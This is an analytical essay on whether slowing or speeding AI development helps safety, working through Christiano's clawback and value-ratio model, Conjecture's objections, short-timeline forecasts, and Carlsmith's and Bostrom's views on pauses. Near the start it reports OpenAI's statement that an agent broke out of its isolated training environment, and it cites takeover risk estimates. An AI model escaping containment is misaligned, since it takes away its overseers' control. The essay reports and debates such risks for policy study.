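By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders were arguing for restraint. In early September, Jakub Pachocki said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). About a week later, Sam Altman said that slowing down to focus on safety would have a downside but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Both have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*).

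The most specific proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and Brockman, the company's president, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

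Neither principle mentions compute overhang. The reasons Constantin reports for them concern human control, monitoring and fairness to cautious developers, who would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent broke out of its isolated training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Someone who thought as Altman did in 2023 might have added that pausing increases the overhang, since chips and methods keep improving while a developer waits.

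This could be a change of mind or the second half of the original plan. The 2023 post said developers should slow down together at critical moments, and the LessWrong reconstruction depended on their doing so once the danger was clear. Some of that is now happening. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But these are unilateral delays of weeks, while the reconstruction assumed a collective slowdown long enough to solve alignment or agree on a longer slowdown.

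Holding at a limit is a kind of pause, so the new proposal can also create an overhang. Its measure is perplexity, essentially the pretraining loss in Pachocki's proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the scores Pachocki published barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set just above GPT-4's score would therefore have held back very little progress and created little overhang. Pretraining has since improved quickly, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. A limit set today would hold back much more, and the size of the jump when it was raised would depend on how far it was raised at once.

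## Do the two conclusions stand or fall together?

The reductio works only if slowing AI down and speeding it up have opposite effects. We can check whether they do with a little algebra, using an argument Paul Christiano made in 2023 in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He argued that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He thought the important questions were how large this effect is and how much more valuable later time is than time now.

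### A model with two numbers

Suppose AI would reach some intermediate level in two years and become dangerous in six. A push to speed up progress now brings the intermediate level forward by a year. But the push uses up some of the easy improvements, so progress after that is slower than it would have been, and AI becomes dangerous after five and a half years. The world loses a year before the intermediate level, but then has four and a half years instead of four before AI becomes dangerous.

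The clawback, c, is the amount of later time gained for each unit of time lost by speeding up now. In this example c is 0.5. The value ratio, v, is how much a unit of time close to dangerous AI is worth for safety, compared with the same amount of time now. If a unit of time now is worth 1, then speeding up by one unit costs 1 and returns c units worth v each:

net effect of speeding up = cv − 1

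Slowing down by one unit gains a unit of time now and loses c units later:

net effect of slowing down = 1 − cv

In the earlier notation for the reductio, B is 1 and H is cv. The three cases below are in years. The middle one is Christiano's example, in which the world loses a year now and gets back half of one later, when years are twice as good.

| Clawback (c) | Value ratio (v) | Speeding up by a year | Slowing down by a year |
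|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 | −1 |

Within this model, the objection is correct. Slowing down a little does net harm only if cv is greater than 1, and in that case speeding up a little does net good.

This doesn't depend much on the details of the model. Unless a graph of safety against the pace of AI progress has a kink or a jump at today's pace, a short enough piece of it there is nearly a straight line. If the line slopes, a small change of pace in one direction reduces safety and a small change in the other increases it. The exception is when today's pace is already exactly the safest, where cv equals 1 and the line is flat. The argument may not hold for large or sudden changes, because c and v need not stay the same over a long pause.

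The model also shows what people in the debate must believe. Soares's 25-year lines of research imply that v is 1, because early and late years count equally. Speeding up could then help only if c were greater than 1, which would mean that hurrying now makes dangerous AI arrive later. Christiano rejected Soares's picture and complained that Soares gave no evidence that alignment work has to proceed one step at a time while capabilities work doesn't.

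Belrose is at the other end. If researchers get little out of extra time with models no stronger than GPT-4, v is large. With v at 10, slowing down does net harm whenever c is above 0.1, but speeding up the same kind of progress then does net good, and a lot of it when c is 0.5.

### Where the numbers come from

Both c and v are guesses. Nobody has measured either of them, and Christiano presented his own figures as rough estimates.

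He expects a positive clawback mainly because several processes drive AI progress at once. Investors gradually put in more money, chips improve, people train for jobs in the field, and companies learn to build products. An impressive new system can speed up these processes, but they still take time. So if AI looks a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner.

For example, if AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train much bigger models next year. To scale up that much again, they must wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and after that for somebody to build new factories. Similarly, Christiano thought it significantly safer for the first transformative AI to need a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because developers who have already spent so much cannot easily multiply their spending again.

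He expected the clawback to be unusually large for agents, systems that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and far less on turning them into agents. He compared this neglect to dry tinder, because later investment would quickly find the easy improvements that earlier investment had missed. His best guess was that a day of acceleration gives back half a day, but he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day.

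Techniques that are easy to discover also have a high clawback. If the only thing holding AI back is that nobody has thought of some fairly obvious method, somebody will soon think of it, and the delay will have gained very little. Christiano put chain-of-thought prompting in this group.

As for v, he guessed that an extra day when AI is very powerful is about twice as good as a day in 2023, and in many cases much better, partly because many more people will be working on the problem by then. He thought the difference was larger for policy work. One extra day in 2023 seemed to him far better than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings.

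These ranges are too wide to determine whether speeding up helps or harms. With v at 2, the effect of speeding up by a year is −1 if c is 0 and +0.8 if c is 0.9. Christiano also thought that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, although he expected the average difference to be smaller. With v at 10 and c at 0.9, the effect would be +8.

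It is hard to agree on the effect of even a single, well-documented event. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. A critic who discussed it with him at length guessed eight to sixteen weeks. They disagreed about the total shift in timelines, even without dividing it into time lost now and time regained later.

The value of present time is also easy to underestimate. A year now produces some research and also lets the safety community recruit and train people, who make later years more productive. A commenter on OpenAI's early history thought that building AI sooner, on more expensive hardware, had done more good than all the direct safety research that a slower pace would have allowed. But the commenter thought the lost time for the community to grow mattered more than either, so the rush did harm on balance. Someone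 who estimates v by comparing only the research done in each year will set it too high.

### When did speed become harmful?

Christiano thought that faster AI progress was probably good for safety until about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and probably bad afterwards. He wrote that the world would probably have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its early-2023 level in 2018, but it would have advanced more slowly from there, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and developers would already have been paying for bigger training runs. People would also have had longer to react to a danger they could see.

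The change of sign makes sense in the model because v compares later time with the present, and the value of present time changes. In 2010 hardly anybody was doing useful work on AI safety, so giving up a year would have meant losing little. By 2023 researchers could experiment on capable language models, and governments and the public had started to pay attention. A year had therefore become more valuable, which made v lower.

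Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would later conclude that really good safety work began only once models were strong enough to show the dangerous behaviour. In that case, faster progress in 2023 would have been beneficial after all.

His overall view in 2023 was closer to the weak overhang claim than the strong one. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and critics said this had sped up AI by making models more useful. He replied that overhang effects would cancel most of the benefit of holding the technique back. "Most" puts cv between 0.5 and 1. At 0.8, for example, speeding up by a year still does harm (−0.2), though slowing down by a year has a benefit of only +0.2.

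He was less sure about language model agents. Overhang alone left him ambivalent about whether people should speed them up or slow them down, and he was similarly ambivalent about many forms of pause. A c of 0.5 and a v of 2 imply ambivalence in both cases. He also thought agents had a separate safety advantage, because people can read the steps they take, so he guessed that faster progress on them was good. Even so, he strongly discouraged people from working on agents to make AI safer, since companies would make those improvements anyway and one more researcher would hardly matter.

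### Speeding up or slowing down everything

In a footnote, Christiano pointed out that the clawback must average zero across all forms of AI progress. If every contribution to AI came a day early, including each new chip, method, investment and trained researcher, then dangerous AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, with no time clawed back.

If c is positive for some inputs, it must therefore be negative for others. Christiano expected c to be positive where investment was low, because a neglected area can expand quickly later, and negative where investment was already high. He thought c was probably positive for all software progress and for spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute.

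An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose AI progress depends only on methods and chips.

| What arrives a year early | Present AI moves ahead by | Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Clawback (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 |
| Chips only | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | −0.75 |
| Both | 1 year | 1 year | 0 |

Better methods move AI ahead by 0.6 years at first, but half of that lead disappears by the time AI becomes dangerous, so c is 0.5. Better chips move AI ahead by 0.4 years at first, and that lead grows to 0.7 years because developers take time to make full use of the chips. The world therefore loses another 0.75 years later for each year lost now, so c is −0.75. The average clawback, weighted by how far each input moves present AI, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.75) = 0.

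When v is 2, a small slowdown in methods has no net value on these figures, while a small slowdown in chips is worth 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 for each unit of time gained now. So a person can consistently be indifferent to a pause on methods research, strongly support slowing chip production, and strongly oppose building more chip factories.

Slowing everything equally has a c of zero, so its net effect is 1 − 0 × v = 1, the full unit of time, however valuable later time is. A pause that slowed chips, methods, investment and recruitment equally would leave no overhang and would only delay dangerous AI. The extra time would be useless unless safety research continued during the pause.

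No government could arrange such a pause exactly, because it would have to hold back even the general economic growth that makes large training runs affordable. But a rule that covers more inputs comes closer, which supports PauseAI's wish to include hardware. Most proposals restrict only training. For that kind of pause, c is probably positive and Belrose's argument is most plausible.

The zero average for c also weakens the case for accelerating AI in general, because speeding up the whole field to avoid an overhang recovers none of the lost time. Anyone arguing for speed has to identify a particular input with a high clawback and argue for accelerating only that input.

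The objection applies to one input at a time. A person who opposes a ban on large training runs because of the overhang ought to want large training runs sooner, but they don't have to want more of the other inputs.

### Conjecture's case for a negative clawback

Conjecture wrote *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* partly in answer to Christiano. Its claim that closing an overhang is itself capability progress doesn't contradict his model, which already counts the lost time as a loss of 1. To show that the loss is larger than he thought, Conjecture needs c to be close to zero or negative.

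The post argues for this with a graph of exponential growth. A small early boost lifts the whole curve, and because growth compounds, the boosted curve reaches the level of lethal AI much sooner. If an early boost really grew this way, c would be negative, and the total time lost by speeding up would be greater than the time lost at the start.

Commenters on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out that exponential growth doesn't work like this. If capability starts at C and grows as C·exp(kt), then jumping ahead by a time d turns it into C·exp(k(t + d)). The new curve reaches every later level exactly d sooner, even though the capability gap between the curves keeps growing. In the model this is a clawback of zero. The boost on Conjecture's graph looked small only because of how the graph was drawn, and one commenter estimated that it equalled a third to a half of all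 the time left.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. It gave the example of a discovery that brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI, which would grow to about $12 billion in ten years at 20 per cent a year. The commenter answered that dollars were the wrong measure and that the only question is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. This seems right. Even if growth is faster than exponential, a field that jumps a year ahead stays a year ahead, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is.

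A negative clawback would need something more, such as an early success that permanently attracts investment that would otherwise never have come. Conjecture believed chain-of-thought prompting had done something like this by making models more impressive to customers and investors. Christiano had heard the idea that momentum makes early progress speed up later progress, but had not seen anyone work it out. He thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite view.

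In the same comments, a researcher at AI Impacts reported some evidence on this question. AI Impacts had compared two simple models of technological progress. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on time, so an unusually large advance today is little help in predicting where the technology will be in ten years, and c is 1. In the second, advances come at random and add up, so a large one brings every later milestone closer, and c is 0. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress, which fits the second model better.

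This is the only attempt in the exchange to check c against data, and it is weak evidence against Christiano. The work was unpublished, the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The dataset also covered technologies whose progress was not slowing down, so it could easily have missed cases in which early gains use up later ones. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right that faster progress now means slower progress later.

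Conjecture also argues that each advance in AI risks catastrophe, and that this risk grows as AI improves. There is no theory of which capabilities are safe with which model, so a technique that is harmless with one model may be disastrous with the next. The formula cv − 1 omits this risk because it assumes that the world survives to benefit from the time it gets back. If speeding up would otherwise break even, as in Christiano's example, any chance that speeding up itself causes a catastrophe makes it harmful.

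Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a little acceleration, the small amounts would add up. The zero average gives this some support. One group working on a single neglected technique may get much of the lost time back, but if many groups speed up many inputs at once, the overall clawback moves towards zero.

Christiano thought the acceleration from ordinary safety research was small in any case. For a deliberately cautious estimate, he assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of AI researchers work on safety, that they advance capabilities a tenth as much as if they were trying to, and that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The side effects would then cancel 1 per cent of the benefit at the low end (0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01) and 10 per cent at the high end. He noted that many people in the safety community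 thought such researchers advance capabilities as much as if they were trying to, or even ten times as much. At ten times, the harm would at least equal the benefit.

The two sides were closer on deliberate acceleration than their tone suggests. Christiano said that people who care about survival should generally want AI to arrive more slowly and smoothly, and that OpenAI's work was probably bad on balance. He thought Anthropic's work was probably good on balance, but it made him uneasy and he would not have done it himself. Conjecture agreed with him that faster progress had once been less harmful, but put the turning point at GPT-2, released in 2019, rather than GPT-3.

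They disagreed more about whether AI had to develop this way. Conjecture thought that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had pushed the field towards single, very large language models and away from something safer it might otherwise have settled on, such as many small systems that each solve part of a problem. If so, moving fast early can do harm by locking in the kind of AI that people build. The model can't represent this, because c and v only measure time.

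### If dangerous AI is a year or two away

In 2023 Christiano added to his estimates a warning that faster progress could do significant net harm if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close. Several forecasters now think it is. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its most important evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how much faster Anthropic's progress has become. From this the forecasters calculate that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to.

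Christiano has become more alarmed too. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). In an interview published a week later, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

The clawback, c, should be smaller if dangerous AI is near. Suppose chips, money and trained people let AI advance by 10 points a year today, and will let it advance by 20 points a year by the time it becomes dangerous. Somebody now discovers a method that adds 10 points at once. That is a year of progress at today's speed but only half a year at the later speed, so dangerous AI arrives half a year sooner and c is 0.5. In general, c is 1 minus the ratio of today's speed to the speed when AI becomes dangerous. If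 that point is near, the speed has little time to rise, so c should be small.

The table below assumes that growth in these outside inputs makes progress 20 per cent faster each year. The figure is invented, but any steady increase gives the same pattern.

| Years until dangerous AI | Speed then, compared with now | Clawback (c) | Value ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 times | 0.84 | 1.2 |
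| 4 | 2.1 times | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 0.17 | 6 |

With four years to go, the break-even point is close to Christiano's c of 0.5 and v of 2. With one year to go, time near the end would have to be worth six times as much as time now for speeding up to do any good. Methods that somebody else would find within a few weeks are an exception, because bringing them forward barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, so their clawback is still close to 1.

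Progress may speed up by much more than 20 per cent in the coming year. Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures that AI itself will accelerate AI progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). But this kind of speed-up gives no time back, because it comes from having more capable AI. If developers reach that capability sooner, the speed-up also starts sooner. Only inputs that grow on their own schedule, such as chip factories, can produce a clawback in this way.

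The value ratio probably falls as well. If AI will be dangerous in a year, we are already close to dangerous AI, so v should be near 1. If v is 1, speeding up does net harm for any c below 1.

Someone could reply that the last few weeks will be far more valuable than the months before them. Patel describes Christiano's hope that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. In that period, AIs could do more alignment research in a day than is done in a month now, which would make v very large. Christiano considered this in 2023 and thought that it cancels out, because the AIs that make those days so productive for safety would also be working on capabilities, making each extra day correspondingly harder to gain.

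Short timelines therefore make overhang a worse reason to oppose slowing down, and a much worse reason to speed up. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms "right now". In 2023, Christiano expected a positive clawback for inputs such as better methods, so the kind of pause he wants should leave some overhang.

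Christiano's main reason, which is not in the model, is that he thinks developers cannot yet protect their methods from theft. If they keep improving those methods and then slow down near the end for safety, a rival could steal them and race ahead. The developers would then lose the valuable late time that, according to the overhang argument, they should try to preserve. Christiano estimates that better security would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

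All of this depends on forecasts that have changed a lot in a short time. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave only even odds that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. If that August forecast is closer to the truth, chips and investment have more time to grow, and both c and v are higher than the November forecasts imply.

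## What premises would let someone reject both halting and racing?

Anyone who thinks that slowing AI down slightly does net harm because of overhang should want to speed it up slightly. But a pause could last for years, and someone might hold another belief that makes both a long pause and a race look dangerous. A belief that people adopt only to avoid the objection is a weak answer to it, so it matters whether they would also apply that belief to other subjects.

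### Harm that grows with the length of a pause

Suppose that delaying AI by d years costs 0.3d + 0.1d² years of later time, and that a later year is worth twice as much as a present one. The delay also gains d years now, so the net gain is:

d − 2(0.3d + 0.1d²) = 0.4d − 0.2d²

A negative d means speeding up.

| Change of pace | Present years gained | Later years gained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
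| Speed up by 1 year | −1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay by 1 year | +1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Delay by 2 years | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Delay by 3 years | +3 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

A three-year halt and a one-year speed-up do equal harm here, so a person can consistently reject both. The clawback is 0.3 for a very short delay but averages 0.6 over three years, so the strong overhang claim is true of the long halt but false of a short one. But this person should also support a one-year delay, which is the best option on the curve.

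With different numbers, the best option can be a little faster than today's pace. If a delay of d years removed 0.6d + 0.1d² later years, the net gain would be −0.2d − 0.2d², and the best policy would be to speed up by half a year, for a gain of 0.05. If the net-gain curve is smooth, rejecting both extremes usually commits a person to a modest change of pace. The exception is a curve that peaks exactly at today's pace, and anyone who believes the curve has that shape still has to answer the reversal test.

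It is less obvious that the harm does grow this way. One new generation of chips brings a fourfold gain in hardware, and a commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected three generations to bring a 64-fold gain. But if capability grows with the logarithm of compute, three generations add only three times as much capability as one. Three generations would then do more than three times the harm only if larger jumps in capability were disproportionately harder to handle. For example, people might cope well with a model one year ahead of anything they have studied and very badly with a model three years ahead.

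The benefits of a pause probably shrink as it gets longer, which bends the curve in the same direction. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts diminishing returns from extra research time while the drawbacks keep growing. People already accept diminishing returns in many other areas, so the premise is not ad hoc. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one.

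Some proposals for slowing AI already seem to call for only a modest change of pace. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. Calero instead proposes adjustable limits on the compute used for AI research, plus a tax on deploying models above a certain capability.

### Costs of changing pace at all

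Someone could oppose both halting and racing without believing that the current pace of AI development is ideal, because changing it might be more trouble than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this reasoning with the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but it isn't clear that the United States should switch. A pause in AI development would need new laws and inspectors, and probably a treaty. A government-backed race would need public money and might provoke other countries into racing too.

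Suppose the clawback is 0.6 and the value ratio is 2, so that slowing down by a year has an effect of −0.2 and speeding up by a year has an effect of +0.2. If any change of pace also does a fixed harm of 0.3, the totals become −0.5 and −0.1, so both changes are harmful overall. But speeding up by two years still gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A fixed harm alone therefore rules out a small speed-up but not a large one.

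They work better in combination with harm that grows. On the curve in the table, the best delay gains 0.2, so if any change of pace brings a fixed loss of 0.3, no change is worthwhile. Someone who accepts both the curve and the fixed loss can consistently defend today's pace, while admitting that a slightly slower one would be better without that loss.

This defence works only if speeding up also has a fixed cost, which is harder to argue. A company that wants to go faster can hire more people and buy more chips without waiting for a treaty. If only a pause has the fixed cost, speeding up by a year in the straight-line example still gains 0.2, and the objection is as strong as before.

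Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate the downsides of a transition, since nobody can measure them all and people rely on intuition for the rest. To avoid this problem, they imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a gene therapy that permanently raises everyone's intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and they ask whether anyone should prevent the resulting rise in intelligence.

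Suppose a shortage of electricity is about to stop the largest AI training runs for a year, while chips and methods keep improving. No laws or inspectors are needed for this slowdown. Someone who would let it happen was only worried about the burden of arranging a pause. But anyone who would pay to prevent it thinks slower progress is worse in itself, and still has to explain why faster progress isn't better.

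### A pause that restrains the careful

If only careful companies and law-abiding countries stop, everyone else can catch up. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. AI work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security would push it into the military.

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimated how long groups with less compute might take to catch up with a paused leader. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, but adds that AI systems doing research could speed up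 the improvement.

Halting could hand the lead to careless developers, a harm that speeding up the whole industry doesn't cause. The belief that a halt would do this is also common outside the overhang debate. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares AI with tax havens, which survive even though governments agree that they want to tax capital, because a country that undercuts the others attracts it.

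But this premise can also be reversed, because if careful developers do harm by slowing down alone, they may do good by speeding up alone and extending their lead. Someone who rejects a pause on this premise can easily end up supporting a race, as long as a careful developer is ahead.

Carlsmith shows how to resist that conclusion with an example in which two countries could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and if the rival does, it is 60 per cent. If both go slowly, it is 10 per cent. When the rival is rushing, you lower the risk by 10 points if you rush and win, but when the rival is going slowly, rushing raises it by 40 points. Each country therefore has good reason to go slowly if it expects the other to, which game theorists call a stag hunt.

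A person who accepts these numbers can oppose both halting alone and racing against a rival who has stopped. They should still want both countries to slow down together, because the numbers give no reason to oppose a pause that binds everyone. Carlsmith warns that a real government might not believe in the danger, and would then race regardless of what the other did.

### Lost time and lifted pauses

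A government can lift a pause, but nobody can recover the time a race uses up or unlearn how to build a model once the method is known. People accept this reasoning about many other irreversible choices, such as felling an ancient forest, which they can still do next year if they leave it standing now.

If a pause is easier to reverse than a race, that is a good reason to be more careful about racing than about pausing. But this premise favours a pause, so it doesn't help someone who wants to reject both. It also fits badly with the strong overhang claim, in which the danger comes when the pause ends. A government that pauses for three years and then regrets it can't recover the gradual progress it gave up.

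An opponent of both policies could use the premise if pauses were also hard to reverse. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that laws will delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market, with no fixed end date. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. Governments could cause such a delay by openly passing an indefinite ban, extending a temporary one, or regulating so strictly that nobody can comply.

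Moratoriums have sometimes ended quickly and sometimes led to lasting bans. Scientists' voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 ended quickly, as did the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. These examples show that a temporary ban can become a lasting one, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how likely that is.

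The standard of proof could prolong an AI pause. If companies must prove that a model is safe, and the main fear is that it would hide its intentions, then according to the post they probably couldn't do so in six months, and perhaps not for decades. The growing overhang would give governments another reason to wait.

Bostrom adds a psychological reason. People might keep putting off superintelligence each time a launch date arrives, as someone who has decided to swim may keep hesitating at the edge of cold water. Even without such weakness of will, those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy people who can wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a world where one dominant country or an international body decides.

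Competition could also make a permanent pause impossible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reports that the price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might gain only a decade. The post concludes that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. A commenter replied that such a police state was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would give up the pause first. If the commenter is right, a permanent pause is less of a danger, but one of ten or twenty years could still happen.

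Carlsmith also doubts that anyone could sustain a pause for decades. He thinks a large group of countries could probably control compute well enough to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but would struggle to check that nobody was secretly improving methods. He also thinks an international pause would be hard to end in an orderly way, because inspectors who approve a new model must learn how it works, and no country will want a rival's inspectors to learn that. A pause without an agreed way out is likely to end in collapse, which is the worst outcome for anyone worried about overhang.

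### Causing danger and allowing it

Most people think drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Someone who applies this distinction to AI could say that a pause causes the danger from overhang and racing causes the danger from lost time, while leaving the pace alone only allows whatever danger already exists.

Suppose causing a harm is w times worse than allowing one of the same size. With the clawback c and the value ratio v from before, speeding up by a year now scores cv − w, and slowing down by a year scores 1 − wcv. Both are negative if w exceeds both cv and 1/(cv). For example, if cv is 2 and w is 3, speeding up scores −1 and slowing down scores −5. Someone who accepts these values can agree that speeding up does more good than harm and still refuse to do it.

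The distinction between causing harm and allowing it is old, and many people hold it for reasons unrelated to AI, so it has more independent support than most of the alternatives. But Bostrom and Ord also mention omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting, even where no moral rule seems to be involved. When everyone's life is at stake, only a very strong version of the distinction would justify choosing the greater danger because one would only be allowing it.

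The premise that causing danger is worse than allowing it also has different implications for governments and AI companies. For a government, banning large training runs and subsidising them are both acts. But for an AI company, training the next model is an act and stopping is an omission, so the premise is a reason to halt. Carlsmith describes a developer that drops out of the race because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway.

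### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith counts overhangs among the costs of slowing AI down, because he worries that the built-up progress could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to it. He is more concerned that international restraint would concentrate power, and that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian countries. He still wants to "build the brakes", meaning to gain the ability to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Some opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only if AI development slows down a lot, and he thinks their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying.

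People can build the ability to pause AI development without pausing it yet. This means doing in advance much of the work that a pause of any length would require, so that they can decide later whether to pause, based on what they have learned about the danger. They also don't have to decide now how long a pause should last.

He has a rough test for whether another year's delay is worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both kinds of risk, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The threshold ranges from about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's long-term survival to about 1 percentage point for someone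 who cares mainly about people alive now. He thinks a delay would easily meet this test for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

Carlsmith therefore supports a limited slowdown, which is roughly what the curve in the table implies. He criticises advocates of a pause who would keep it in place until somebody proves that AI is safe, because waiting has downsides too. He prefers restraint in stages, with a standard to meet before each stage, and accepts that the downsides could outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. The overhang objection doesn't work against his position because he holds only the weak overhang claim.

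His calculation describes an ideal world in which everyone slows down and nobody cheats. He is much less confident about real international agreements, and his support for working towards them depends on political attitudes changing as AI becomes more powerful. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

### Bostrom's advice to hurry and then wait

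Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, which represents ordinary ageing and illness. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, raising their remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately gives them longer lives on average than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

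The choice is rarely between now and never, so he then asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. Rearranging his formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about nine years to fall to that level.

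Carlsmith thinks 2.5 per cent is too high. With his figure of 0.75 per cent, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6 per cent, which takes around 20 years. That figure suits short delays better, because it is the share of people who die in a year. Over a long delay, today's population gets older and its death rate rises, so the best answer within the model is probably somewhere between the two.

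The advice to hurry comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research goes faster once AGI exists because researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Until then, they can only study weaker systems. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and slower progress after that because the easy problems will have been solved.

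Bostrom's model optimizes both how fast to reach AGI and how long to pause before deploying it widely. He summarizes the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios, AGI arrives sooner under the best plan than it otherwise would. In one case, where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. In other cases, the best plan is to speed up the early stage and then pause long enough that superintelligence arrives no earlier than it would have.

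A person can want to speed up now and pause later, whereas the overhang objection compares slowing down now with speeding up now. If developers save a year before AGI and use it for a pause afterwards, the clawback is 1, because they choose to give the year back. The exchange is worthwhile if a year with AGI available is worth more than a year now.

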